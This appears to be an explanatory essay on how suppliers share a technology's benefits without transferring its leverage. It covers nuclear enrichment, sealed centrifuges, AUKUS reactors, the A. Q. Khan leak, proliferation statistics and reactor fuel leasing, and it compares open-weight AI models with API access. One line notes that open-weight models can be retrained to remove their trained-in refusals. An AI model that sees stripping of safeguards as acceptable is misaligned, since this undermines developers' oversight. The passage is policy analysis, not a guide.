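# Sharing the benefits of a technology without transferring the leverage it confers

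## Why a supplier would share a technology's benefits but not its power

Some technologies are useful in ordinary life but also let whoever controls them threaten or pressure others. Nuclear energy is the standard example. A state can generate electricity with reactor fuel bought from abroad, but if it owns an enrichment plant, it can use the same machines that enrich the fuel to make material for a nuclear bomb. Governments that readily sell the fuel will usually refuse to sell the plant.

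The supplier is the state or firm that controls a technology, and the recipient is the state that receives its benefits. A benefit is what the recipient gains from peaceful use of the technology, such as electricity from a nuclear reactor, income or better services. Leverage is the power to threaten, coerce or bargain that comes from controlling the technology, such as the route to a bomb that nuclear technology can provide. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem of sharing benefits without leverage. A company can let foreign hospitals and software firms use its AI model over the internet while keeping the model itself on its own machines.

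Suppliers share for ordinary reasons, such as payment and the goodwill of allies, and also to discourage recipients from developing the technology themselves. A state with a dependable supply of nuclear fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, and a state with good access to someone else's AI has less reason to race to develop its own.

Almost every benefit gives its recipient some power. Cheap electricity can also run arms factories, and a large enough gift of money can upset a regional balance of power. The important questions are how much strength the recipient gains and how suddenly, for reasons that theorists of war have explained.

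### Why a good that strengthens its buyer is hard to sell

In ordinary trade, a seller need not think about the goods after the sale. If the goods make the buyer stronger, the seller also has to account for worse terms in every later deal between them. The political scientist James Fearon modelled this in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), using two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much land each side held in the previous round. Land is therefore both a prize and a source of strength, and neither state can commit to not using the strength it gains.

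In Fearon's model, the states never fight as long as a little more land brings only a little more strength. One side gives up land in slices too small to be worth a war, and these slices are much smaller than they would be if land had no military value. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Let c be the responding state's cost of war, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that states put on the next round relative to the present one. The proposing state then gains c(1 − δ)² of the territory per round, whereas it would gain c(1 − δ) in one step if land had no effect on power. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, it gains a hundredth of the territory per round instead of a tenth at once, so the same transfer takes ten rounds. States in this position turn down offers that they would accept if future power were not at stake.

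Bargaining can break down when a small concession suddenly makes the recipient much stronger. Fearon's example is a river or mountain range, where a foothold on the far side gives a state a sudden military advantage. Both states would be better off if the one gaining the foothold took it and then stopped. But that state would have a strong incentive to press further, and the other, knowing this, may prefer to fight at once.

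Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic land. Peace fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the total the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's model, even a tiny shift can cause war between very patient states, because the losses from fighting become negligible relative to the value of the future. Powell corrected this by assuming that war destroys a fixed fraction d of everything at stake, so the probability of victory must jump by at least d/(1 − d) for war to occur. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

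Neither man was writing about technology sales, so applying their reasoning about territory to reactors is an inference, though a short one. A shipment of reactor fuel adds slightly to what the recipient could do in a war, while an enrichment plant may add a great deal. The buyer's promise never to use the plant for bombs is least credible once the plant is running. The seller's problem is also worse than the analogy suggests, because a supplier that refuses a deal usually just keeps its plant. That is far less harmful to it than a war, so a much smaller shift in power is enough to stop the sale.

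If a supplier could provide nuclear electricity without the leverage that comes with the technology, the deal would be an ordinary trade, and neither side would have to trust a promise about future strength. The two sides can also bargain over the source of the shift in power. In many nuclear supply schemes, the recipient agrees to forgo its own enrichment plant in return for fuel.

### Two tests that pull against each other

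Such a bargain also creates a commitment problem for the recipient. A state that gives up its own plant and buys fuel instead weakens its position, because the supplier can later threaten to stop deliveries and has no sure way to commit not to. A scheme for sharing benefits therefore has to limit the power the recipient gains and also protect the recipient from such threats.

The recipient fears a cutoff, in which the supplier withdraws something the recipient has come to rely on. The more the recipient relies on the supply, the more a cutoff harms it. The supplier worries that the recipient will convert the supply, using what was intended for its benefit to gain a capability the supplier meant to withhold. For example, a state might feed imported reactor fuel into a secret enrichment plant.

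The supplier's power to cut off supply makes sharing safe for it, since it can stop if the recipient begins to convert the benefit into power or breaks its side of the bargain. The same power makes reliance risky for the recipient, which may lose its supply in a dispute that has nothing to do with conversion. Making the benefit irrevocable would remove that risk but leave the supplier without a remedy.

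How quickly a cutoff hurts the recipient depends greatly on the benefit. Money already paid is hard to withdraw. A power reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and fresh fuel in storage buys further time. A provider of an AI service can close an account in minutes. Arrangements such as a fuel bank, which holds reactor fuel material for states that lose their normal supply for political reasons, can also take the decision partly away from a single supplier. The threat of a cutoff restrains a recipient only if the loss would hurt before conversion has succeeded. For example, a shortage that starts after twelve months would do little to deter a state that could turn its fuel into a weapon in three.

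### Enrichment, reactor fuel and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Anything under 20 percent is low-enriched uranium (LEU). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, gives 20 percent as the threshold for highly enriched uranium and about 90 percent as the usual mark for weapon-grade. LEU isn't suitable for a bomb without further enrichment because a chain reaction needs more material as enrichment falls, until the device would be too bulky to deliver. For scale, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 2004) puts the uranium in the Hiroshima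 bomb at about 60 kilograms.

These percentages are a poor guide to the effort involved, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU if the plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. About 143 of those are needed to reach 4 percent, and about 177 to reach 20 percent. Most of the work is removing uranium-238 at the start. By the 4 percent stage, the plant has reduced more than 200 kilograms of natural uranium to 27.

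LEU can't be used directly in a weapon, but it takes much less work to turn into bomb material than natural uranium does. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, or NPEC (2004), described how a state with any enrichment plant, open or secret, could seize fresh fuel rods, crush the pellets, convert them chemically for the centrifuges and produce bomb material with a fifth of the effort needed to start from natural uranium. The 193 SWU calculation puts the remaining work at about a quarter, and a bomb maker willing to waste some material can reduce it further. A state without an enrichment plant can't take advantage of this.

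The enrichment plant itself is far more dangerous. IEER (2005) calculated that 1 percent of the enrichment capacity needed for a thousand large reactors could make material for at least 175 weapons a year. That 1 percent would fuel ten reactors, so a plant sized for one reactor could make material for about seventeen weapons annually. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* estimates that nearly 6,000 early-generation centrifuges could turn natural uranium into about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade material within a year. By these figures, those centrifuges have less than a tenth of the capacity needed to fuel one large reactor, which is why a modest "civilian" enrichment plant worries other states more than a large reactor does.

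Reactors open a second route to a bomb. As a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and ends up as plutonium, which also works in bombs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that power reactors are not a major proliferation threat, because their spent fuel is only about 1 percent plutonium and a bomb's worth would take a very long time to accumulate. NPEC disagreed, and urged suppliers to stop providing light-water reactors, the most common type, to any state that might divert the fuel. NPEC has the stronger case on quantity, since a large reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 200 kilograms of plutonium, and a bomb needs less than ten. The main obstacle is extracting the plutonium, because spent fuel is so radioactive that a state has to build a shielded chemical plant to do it. The International Atomic Energy Agency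 (IAEA) has safeguards, consisting of accounting, cameras and inspections, that are meant to catch either kind of diversion early.

### Sorting the safe from the dangerous in 1946

Within a year of Hiroshima, American officials tried to separate the benefits of nuclear technology from the power it confers. Dean Acheson of the State Department led a committee on the problem, and David Lilienthal led its board of consultants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, outright or after subtle alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and building the weapon. These activities included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. The report proposed giving an international authority a monopoly over them.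 It considered inspection alone an unworkable way to police national plants because of rivalry between nations.

Everything else could stay open to states and companies. The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, more marginally, power reactors that burn "denatured" fuel. Denaturing bomb material means mixing in an isotope that makes it unsuitable for explosives and that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. LEU is uranium denatured in this way. The consultants guessed that a state that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

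The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that safe reactors need material that only dangerous plants can make, and that the dangerous plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors. Somebody must therefore always run the dangerous plants, and whoever does can cut off the supply. The consultants wanted a body responsible to all peoples to run them. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan that grew out of the report, and the dangerous plants stayed under national control.

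Public discussion soon exaggerated the protection denaturing offered, and the State Department (1946) released a correction by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plant. They warned that it would be unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. NPEC made much the same point in 2004. How easily a recipient can turn fuel into bombs depends on what else it owns, so the same fuel may be safe to sell to one state but not to another.

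The committee also expected its line to move as techniques improved, and did not trust any control agency that lacked the skill to redraw it. It had to guard knowledge as well as material and plants. In its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946), the committee counted knowledge, down to "the intimate practical details of know-how", as part of the American monopoly, and accepted that passing it on could speed up a rival's bomb.

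### Training, weights and access to an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, which is the expensive part. They run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while a procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

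A developer can let others use a model without giving them its weights. Under application programming interface (API) access, users send requests over a network to the provider's computers, which run the model and return only the answers. The provider can read requests, refuse some, limit their number and end the service at will. A developer can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. No one can then recall the copies, and recipients can retrain them at modest cost, even to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model.

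Open weights do very well on the lasting supply test, since the supplier can withdraw only future models, but badly on the conversion test. API access suits the supplier much better than the recipient. It is more like buying electricity from a foreign power station than buying fuel. When the service stops, the recipient keeps only the answers it has already received. Those answers can still matter, since they may include working software and technical designs, and the recipient can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

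AI differs from uranium in two ways that matter when designing a sharing scheme. Reactor fuel gets used up, so a recipient has to come back for more, whereas a model file lasts indefinitely and can be copied for almost nothing. And an inspector can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, but no comparable measure exists for an AI model. The skill that lets a model find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software also lets it find flaws in an enemy's software. An API provider therefore has to separate benefit from leverage one request at a time, using filters and monitoring that will sometimes block beneficial requests and allow dangerous ones.

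A state that obtains the weights of a strong model can use the model as it likes, but it would still need chips, data and engineering experience to train the next one.

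## Choosing what to hand over: money, services, sealed equipment or know-how

A supplier can share the benefits of a technology at almost any point in the chain that produces them. A state that wants to gain from nuclear energy could take a share of the profits from reactors abroad, import the electricity, or sign a contract for fuel. It could also run an enrichment plant that it is not allowed to open, hold a stock of uranium, or acquire the drawings and training to build the whole industry at home. Roughly in that order, these options give the recipient more power and tend to leave it with more if supply stops, so the deals that worry a supplier least often give the recipient the most reason to fear a cutoff.

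### Six forms of sharing

| Form | What the recipient can do while supply lasts | What it has the day after a cutoff | What it could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the proceeds | Buy whatever others will sell it, including weapons | The money already paid | Nothing |
| Finished outputs, such as electricity, medicines or software | Use or resell them | Whatever it has stored; software lasts, electricity mostly doesn't | Nothing from electricity, a good deal from software and technical designs |
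| Continuing service, such as leased fuel or API access | Run its reactors, hospitals or offices on the supplier's system | The fuel already in the reactor, or the AI model's past answers | Whatever the outputs reveal |
| Sealed equipment | Run the machines at full capacity | Working machines, until they fail or need the supplier's parts | Little, unless it opens a machine and has the industry to reproduce it |
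| Material, such as uranium | Process it in any plant it owns | The unused stock | Nothing, though it may be able to convert the material |
| Designs with training | Build, repair and improve its own plant | Everything except further help | All of it, and it can pass copies to others |

Money transfers no technical skill, yet the recipient keeps what has already been paid after a quarrel with the provider. The recipient's risk is that the government or company providing the money can quietly stop future payments.

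The order is rough because what is supplied matters as well as the form it takes. A sealed enrichment plant gives its host a much quicker route to a bomb than a stock of low-enriched uranium gives a state with no plant. AI model weights are hard to place in the order because a recipient can run them like equipment and copy them like technical drawings.

### Where proposals for sharing AI fit

The fullest list of options for AI is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The paper sorts the proposals into three groups that follow the stages of production: sharing the resources developers need to build advanced systems, sharing access to those systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. Each of the first two groups spans several steps on the scale of power,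 while sharing the proceeds fits a single one.

Sharing proceeds means cash transfers, company shares or a global fund. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies commit in advance to give away a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold, which might be set at a tangible fraction of world output. Dennis and colleagues see flexibility as the main advantage of sharing proceeds, because recipients can spend money on things unrelated to AI, but they are less hopeful about getting anyone to pay. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, but by the time of their paper it reportedly planned to drop the cap. Governments have a poor record too, with only five of 31 OECD countries exceeding the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

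Access covers both API accounts and open-weight models. Dennis and colleagues group them because both spare the recipient the cost of development, but a supplier worried about power should treat them very differently, because a provider can close an API account but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

The resources that can be shared vary even more widely, and include computing power, data, technical talent, and information about training methods. Teaching engineers or explaining how to train a model passes on know-how. Renting out computing power over the internet is a service, which the provider can adjust or withdraw. Shipping chips comes closest to handing over sealed equipment, because hardly any country could manufacture copies. Some researchers want to build controls into the chips so that a supplier could limit how the recipient uses them. Dennis and colleagues judged that this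 would need substantial further research.

The report also points out that these resources are of little use on their own. A country with chips but no engineers can't do much with the chips. This frustrates recipients, but it lets a supplier share one input generously as long as it holds back another. On a larger scale, recipients also depend on infrastructure such as roads, power lines and internet connections. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and an API account is almost no use to them. The report therefore recommends starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications in areas such as farming or health care. A program that only recognises crop diseases gives recipients much less power than a general model that can also recognise them.

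Dennis and colleagues list five challenges that apply to every option. Sharing may be redundant, because markets might spread the benefits anyway. It may be intractable, because it requires companies and governments to act against their own interests. It may increase risks, by helping people misuse AI or by adding competitors who cut corners on safety. Geopolitical rivalry may constrain it, since leading states are least willing to share AI when it matters most strategically. And powerful states may use sharing for coercion.

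Suppliers worry that recipients will convert what they receive to harmful uses, while recipients worry that suppliers will coerce them by threatening to cut them off. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways coercion could happen. A leading state could let others come to rely on its models, then threaten to revoke access unless they adopt its policies. It could also restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for an agreement that protects its lead. The recipient would then give something up for a benefit it might have had without a sharing scheme.

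Their list treats the two problems separately, although the remedies conflict. Monitoring how recipients use shared computing power reduces the danger of misuse but also gives the supplier the visibility and control that recipients fear. Dennis and colleagues accept this and want recipient countries involved in designing the schemes. That may produce better terms, but the supplier would still control access.

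### Centrifuges that the host may run but not open

Sealed equipment could resolve this conflict, because the recipient owns or hosts a working machine while the supplier keeps the design. The longest experience with this approach comes from uranium enrichment. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, became one of the world's largest enrichers. Its centrifuges now come from Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco owns jointly with the French nuclear firm Orano.

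Two plants outside Urenco's founding countries use these centrifuges. Urenco's American subsidiary opened one near Eunice, New Mexico, in 2010, and Orano began production at the other, Georges Besse II in southern France, in 2011. Before either plant could go ahead, the governments signed treaties that keep the centrifuge technology classified and limit the plants to peaceful purposes. The manufacturer makes the components, and its own staff assemble and install the machines. The host gets jobs and a secure domestic source of enriched uranium, but no right to the technology. France also saves electricity, because Georges Besse II needs about a fiftieth as much as the country's previous enrichment plant, which used an older process and consumed roughly the output of three power reactors.

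Centrifuges are unusually well suited to being supplied as sealed equipment. Each one spins inside a closed vacuum casing and can run for many years without maintenance, and operators usually leave failed ones in place, so the host has no practical reason to look inside. If the machines needed regular repair, the supplier would have to train local technicians, which would spread knowledge, or keep its own staff on site indefinitely, which would give it another way to cut off supply.

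However, both hosts, France and the United States, already had nuclear weapons and decades of enrichment experience. The suppliers were protecting commercial secrets and keeping the design from spreading further, so the success of these plants is little evidence of how well sealing would work against a host that wanted its first bomb.

A host can also misuse an enrichment plant without opening its sealed centrifuges, by reconnecting the pipes between groups of machines or feeding enriched uranium back in for another pass. IEER's warning about modest civilian plants therefore applies equally to plants with sealed centrifuges. Sealing keeps the host from copying the machines or building a second plant in secret, but preventing misuse of the first plant requires inspectors, and governments willing to act on what the inspectors find.

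For enrichment, sealed supply protects the recipient much better than the supplier. After a cutoff, the host's centrifuges keep running, and it can buy natural uranium from several countries. It can't get replacements or expand, but that might not matter for a decade. The supplier could try to keep some control by designing machines that stop working when someone moves or opens them, or by owning and staffing the plant itself, as Urenco does in New Mexico. But the host government can still seize the plant.

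### Submarine reactors welded shut for life

Sealing equipment protects a supplier better when the equipment consumes dangerous material than when it produces such material. The most ambitious current example is AUKUS, a partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the plan announced in March 2023, Australia would buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with the option of two more, and then build a new class designed with Britain. Both classes run on nuclear reactors but carry conventional weapons.

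Each reactor would arrive as a complete, welded unit with its fuel already inside. The fuel in a Virginia-class submarine lasts about 33 years, the planned life of the vessel, so Australia never has to refuel it. Australia needs no enrichment plant or fuel factory, and has committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel as part of the programme.

Sealing the fuel inside a naval reactor protects it by making it hard to remove unseen. American and British naval reactors burn weapon-grade uranium, which would need no further enrichment for use in a bomb. Outside estimates put the amount in one submarine in the hundreds of kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms is enough for a basic bomb. To get at the fuel, Australia would have to cut open the hull and the reactor, which would be intensely radioactive after any period of use. It would then have to dissolve the fuel in a chemical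 plant that it doesn't have. This would destroy an extremely expensive submarine, and the United States and Britain would be likely to notice.

Submarine reactors are harder to inspect than power stations. Navies won't let inspectors examine reactor designs, and the standard IAEA agreement allows a state to withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards while it is in a submarine. Australia and the IAEA have been negotiating a special arrangement to cover this. Critics worry less about Australia than about the next state to claim the same exemption, which might enrich its own submarine fuel and keep it in a form that is much easier to divert.

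AUKUS also shows that sealed equipment may protect a recipient only narrowly against cutoff. Before delivery, Australia depends on American politics. Congress requires the president to certify that a transfer won't weaken the US Navy's undersea forces, and the 2024 agreement on transferring reactors and fuel lets any of the three parties leave with a year's notice. After delivery, the fuel is safe from cutoff for three decades, but the submarines still need spare parts, software, weapons and shipyard support, mostly from their suppliers, and would soon be stuck in port without them.

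The benefit in this case is itself military. The suppliers want Australia to have the power of a nuclear-powered submarine, but not the reactor's design or the means to make a bomb. Even a sealed machine needs skilled operators, though, so some know-how goes with it. Australian sailors attend US Navy nuclear schools, serve aboard American submarines and learn to operate a naval reactor. That is still far from knowing how to manufacture its fuel.

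### How centrifuge designs escaped from Amsterdam

The best-known loss of centrifuge technology came through a contractor's employee, not through a customer or a broken seal. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had trained in Europe, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 his employer had him help translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. After India tested a nuclear device that May, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister.

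A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs for more than one type of centrifuge and the names of companies that supplied the parts. The list of suppliers was arguably as useful as the drawings, because Pakistan could order components that its own industry couldn't make. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors hadn't properly served the summons.

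Stolen drawings were not enough by themselves for Pakistan to build a nuclear weapon. According to the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, some fifteen years after Khan left Amsterdam.

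Much of that time went into acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody manages to write down. The metal cylinders in a centrifuge spin at roughly 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep them from crashing. This is why the far end of the scale is designs *with training*, and a supplier that gives only drawings passes on much less.

Once Pakistan had the complete package, it could supply others. Kroenig lists transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002, and regards them as Pakistani state policy rather than private smuggling because senior officials supported them. Urenco's governments thus lost control of the technology first to a state they had never agreed to supply, and then to that state's customers. Sealing the customer's equipment does not protect designs in the supplier's own offices, so anyone planning such a scheme also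 has to count the subcontractors, translators and parts makers who handle those designs. Their number grows with every plant the supplier builds.

### Which transfers have led to weapons

A single case can't show whether a particular kind of transfer makes weapons more likely, because the recipient might have built them anyway. Several political scientists have therefore compared many countries over time.

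Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how much "sensitive assistance" changes the risk that a country without the bomb acquires it in a given year, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. He uses the term for help with designing or building a nuclear weapon, a significant supply of weapon-grade material, or help with building plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. Power reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges don't count.

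The risk was about eight times as high (711 percent higher) for countries that had received sensitive help. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, it was more than four times as high (338 percent higher). This comparison is more persuasive because it leaves out countries that never wanted a bomb. When Kroenig paired recipients with otherwise similar countries that had received no help, the effect rose above 1,200 percent.

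These large numbers rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports that the result holds if he removes any one of the three but becomes statistically insignificant if he removes any two. Eight of the twelve recipients on his list, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, are not known to have built a weapon. Egypt is an awkward example for him because his text presents it as a state that failed for lack of foreign help, while his table lists France as assisting it with reprocessing in 1980.

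Suppliers also chose whom to help. Kroenig found in other work that states tend to give sensitive assistance to countries that share an enemy with them. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the mainland. A country with a powerful enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb. Kroenig controls for rivalry, but his yes-or-no measure can't capture how frightened a government is, so the true effect of the assistance is probably smaller than 711 percent. Still, the help seems to have made a difference in Israel and Pakistan. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Israel assembled a weapon by 1967.

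It is much less clear whether ordinary civilian help is also dangerous. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that it is. In a dataset of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially when they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors raised the likelihood. By this account, no assistance is ["proliferation-proof"](#), and the major suppliers should reconsider how much they offer.

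Kroenig found the opposite for reactors. Countries that had ever received foreign help in building a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of his model. He suggested that the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working, with countries giving up the chance of a bomb in return for peaceful technology. In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it, and he took part in the exchange.

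Fuhrmann counted agreements, but more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. The political scientist Nicholas Miller later counted reactors instead, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme in 0.17 percent of years, against 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the result reverses, to 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent.

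That reversal rests on only five weapons programmes. The 0.51 percent represents four of them, and the 0.17 percent represents one, Argentina's. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, the difference shrank to 40 percent higher odds, which was far from statistically significant, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Energy programmes had no significant effect in any of the nine versions of his model, and the estimate was slightly negative in seven. He also found 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued a weapon.

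Energy programmes made little difference to success either. Of the states that pursued the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired it, compared with three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea among the states with an energy programme changes the rates to 50 and about 29 percent, so these comparisons are not very reliable. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power. They are good evidence only against a large effect.

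His explanation is more useful to a supplier than his averages. A nuclear energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but it also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members require safeguards on their exports. Most countries with reactors could therefore expect sanctions to threaten their electricity supply. On this argument, sharing civilian nuclear technology is fairly safe for the supplier because the recipient's fuel can still be cut off.

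Miller's findings don't show that all civilian help is safe. He left out research reactors and didn't test whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons, which he thought close to true by definition. Fuhrmann's warning about training scientists therefore still stands, though the agreements behind it may partly reflect which governments were already interested in a bomb. Together, the studies support strict limits on sharing enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs, and much looser rules for reactors and their fuel. The United States followed roughly that policy for decades. Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes the Trump administration as loosening it, with South Korea and Saudi Arabia poised in 2026 to move toward producing their own fissile material.

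### What withholding achieves if states can build centrifuges themselves

All of this assumes that a state needs a supplier, which R. Scott Kemp disputed in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Miller, who relies on Kemp's argument, summarises it as follows. A country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run gas centrifuges on its own and use them to make bomb material, without a reactor or an energy programme. The plant would give off almost no detectable signs, and most of the countries that developed centrifuges independently did so without anyone noticing.

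If Kemp is right, refusing to sell enrichment technology delays a determined state but does not stop it. Khan's theft would then have saved Pakistan time and money on something it might eventually have managed alone. Iraq's record gives some reason for doubt. Kroenig notes that between 1981 and 1991 Iraq failed with centrifuges and several other enrichment methods, spent billions of dollars, and settled on an older electromagnetic process. But Kemp's claim concerns what a competent small team can do, and Iraq may have failed as much because of how it ran its programme as because centrifuges are difficult. The two positions are compatible if withholding the technology works mainly against states that are poorly organised or in a hurry.

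Kemp's argument also implies that a supplier gains little by denying equipment to a state that can make its own, and that denial may push the work out of sight. Selling that state reactors and fuel brings in inspectors and makes it dependent on a supply it would hesitate to lose. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a substantial reactor. Iraq pursued enrichment instead, largely without outside knowledge, and by Miller's account it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme.

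## Leasing reactor fuel and taking it back

A state that depends on imported fuel for its electricity has a reason to avoid sanctions, but the used fuel, which contains plutonium, normally stays on its territory. Under a fuel lease, the supplier delivers finished fuel, the recipient burns it, and the supplier takes the used fuel back. The recipient gets electricity without keeping the waste, and it needs no enrichment plant, fuel factory or chemical plant of its own. Russia is the main supplier offering these terms for power reactors. The most contested example is Bushehr, the Russian-built plant on Iran's Gulf coast.

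### From the fuel factory to the return cask

The supplier enriches the uranium, bakes it into ceramic pellets, seals the pellets in metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies several metres long. Each assembly suits one type of reactor, so the customer can't quickly switch to another seller.

When the fuel arrives, IAEA inspectors count the assemblies, check them against the shipping records and seal them in storage. Bushehr's first load was 163 assemblies and 17 spares, enriched to 3.6 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*. It weighed 82 tons and arrived in shipments between December 2007 and January 2008. All the Russian assemblies stay under IAEA seal until the operators load them, according to NTI.

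About once a year the operators shut the reactor down and replace part of the fuel, roughly 20 tonnes in a reactor of this size. They move the used assemblies under water to a cooling pond, where they must stay for several years because they are too hot and radioactive to transport. Cranes then load them into heavy shielded casks, which go by ship or rail to the supplier's storage site or reprocessing plant.

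The cooling period is the weak point of any lease. If spent fuel has to cool for five years before it is returned, the pond will always hold about 100 tonnes of it, containing roughly a tonne of plutonium, even if both sides honor the lease.

### The plutonium in the pond

The IAEA measures the danger in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the agency can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so a tonne of it holds slightly more than one significant quantity.

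Specialists disagree about how useful this plutonium is. The Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences* describes plutonium from the normal operation of a light-water reactor as unsuitable for weapons. But the United States disclosed in 1977 that in 1962 it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The plutonium's poor quality makes a bomb harder to design and less predictable, but not impossible. An operator could also get a better grade by unloading the fuel early, though inspectors would notice the shutdown.

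The lack of a reprocessing plant is a firmer barrier, and Iran has no known plant, though it did separate plutonium in laboratory experiments in the 1990s, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A state can also wait, because the radiation that makes spent fuel hard to steal or process fades over decades, making an old stockpile a more convenient source of plutonium than a new one. Taking the fuel back removes this option and leaves the recipient with little reason to build a reprocessing plant.

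### Why few suppliers will take it

Most fuel sellers leave the spent fuel with the customer. Britain and France reprocessed foreign fuel for decades, but their contracts came to require customers to take back the radioactive waste. The separated plutonium also remained the customer's property, whereas a supplier worried about weapons would want the customer to give it up.

Voters rarely welcome foreign nuclear waste. The United States has roughly 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel from its own power reactors and nowhere to store it permanently. It has accepted used fuel from foreign research reactors, some of it highly enriched, but South Carolina went to court in the 1990s to keep shipments out. In 2016 an official inquiry in South Australia recommended looking into a facility to store other countries' spent fuel, and projected profits of more than A$100 billion. A citizens' jury then studied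 the plan, and two-thirds of its members opposed it under any circumstances.

Russia has had an easier time politically, despite public opposition. Environmental groups there collected about 2.5 million signatures for a referendum against importing nuclear waste, but election officials rejected enough signatures to stop the vote. Parliament legalised imports of foreign spent fuel in 2001. Russia also had experience from the Soviet era, when Moscow took back spent fuel from reactors it had supplied in Eastern Europe and Finland.

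Even Russia can reprocess only a limited amount of returned fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel reprocessing at Mayak in 2024* (2025) gives Russia's RT-1 plant a nominal capacity of 400 tonnes a year and an actual throughput of about 110 to 130 tonnes. Spent fuel from six reactors the size of Bushehr would take up all of the actual throughput. Russia can store the fuel instead, but its stock of foreign waste would then grow.

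### What Russia and Iran agreed

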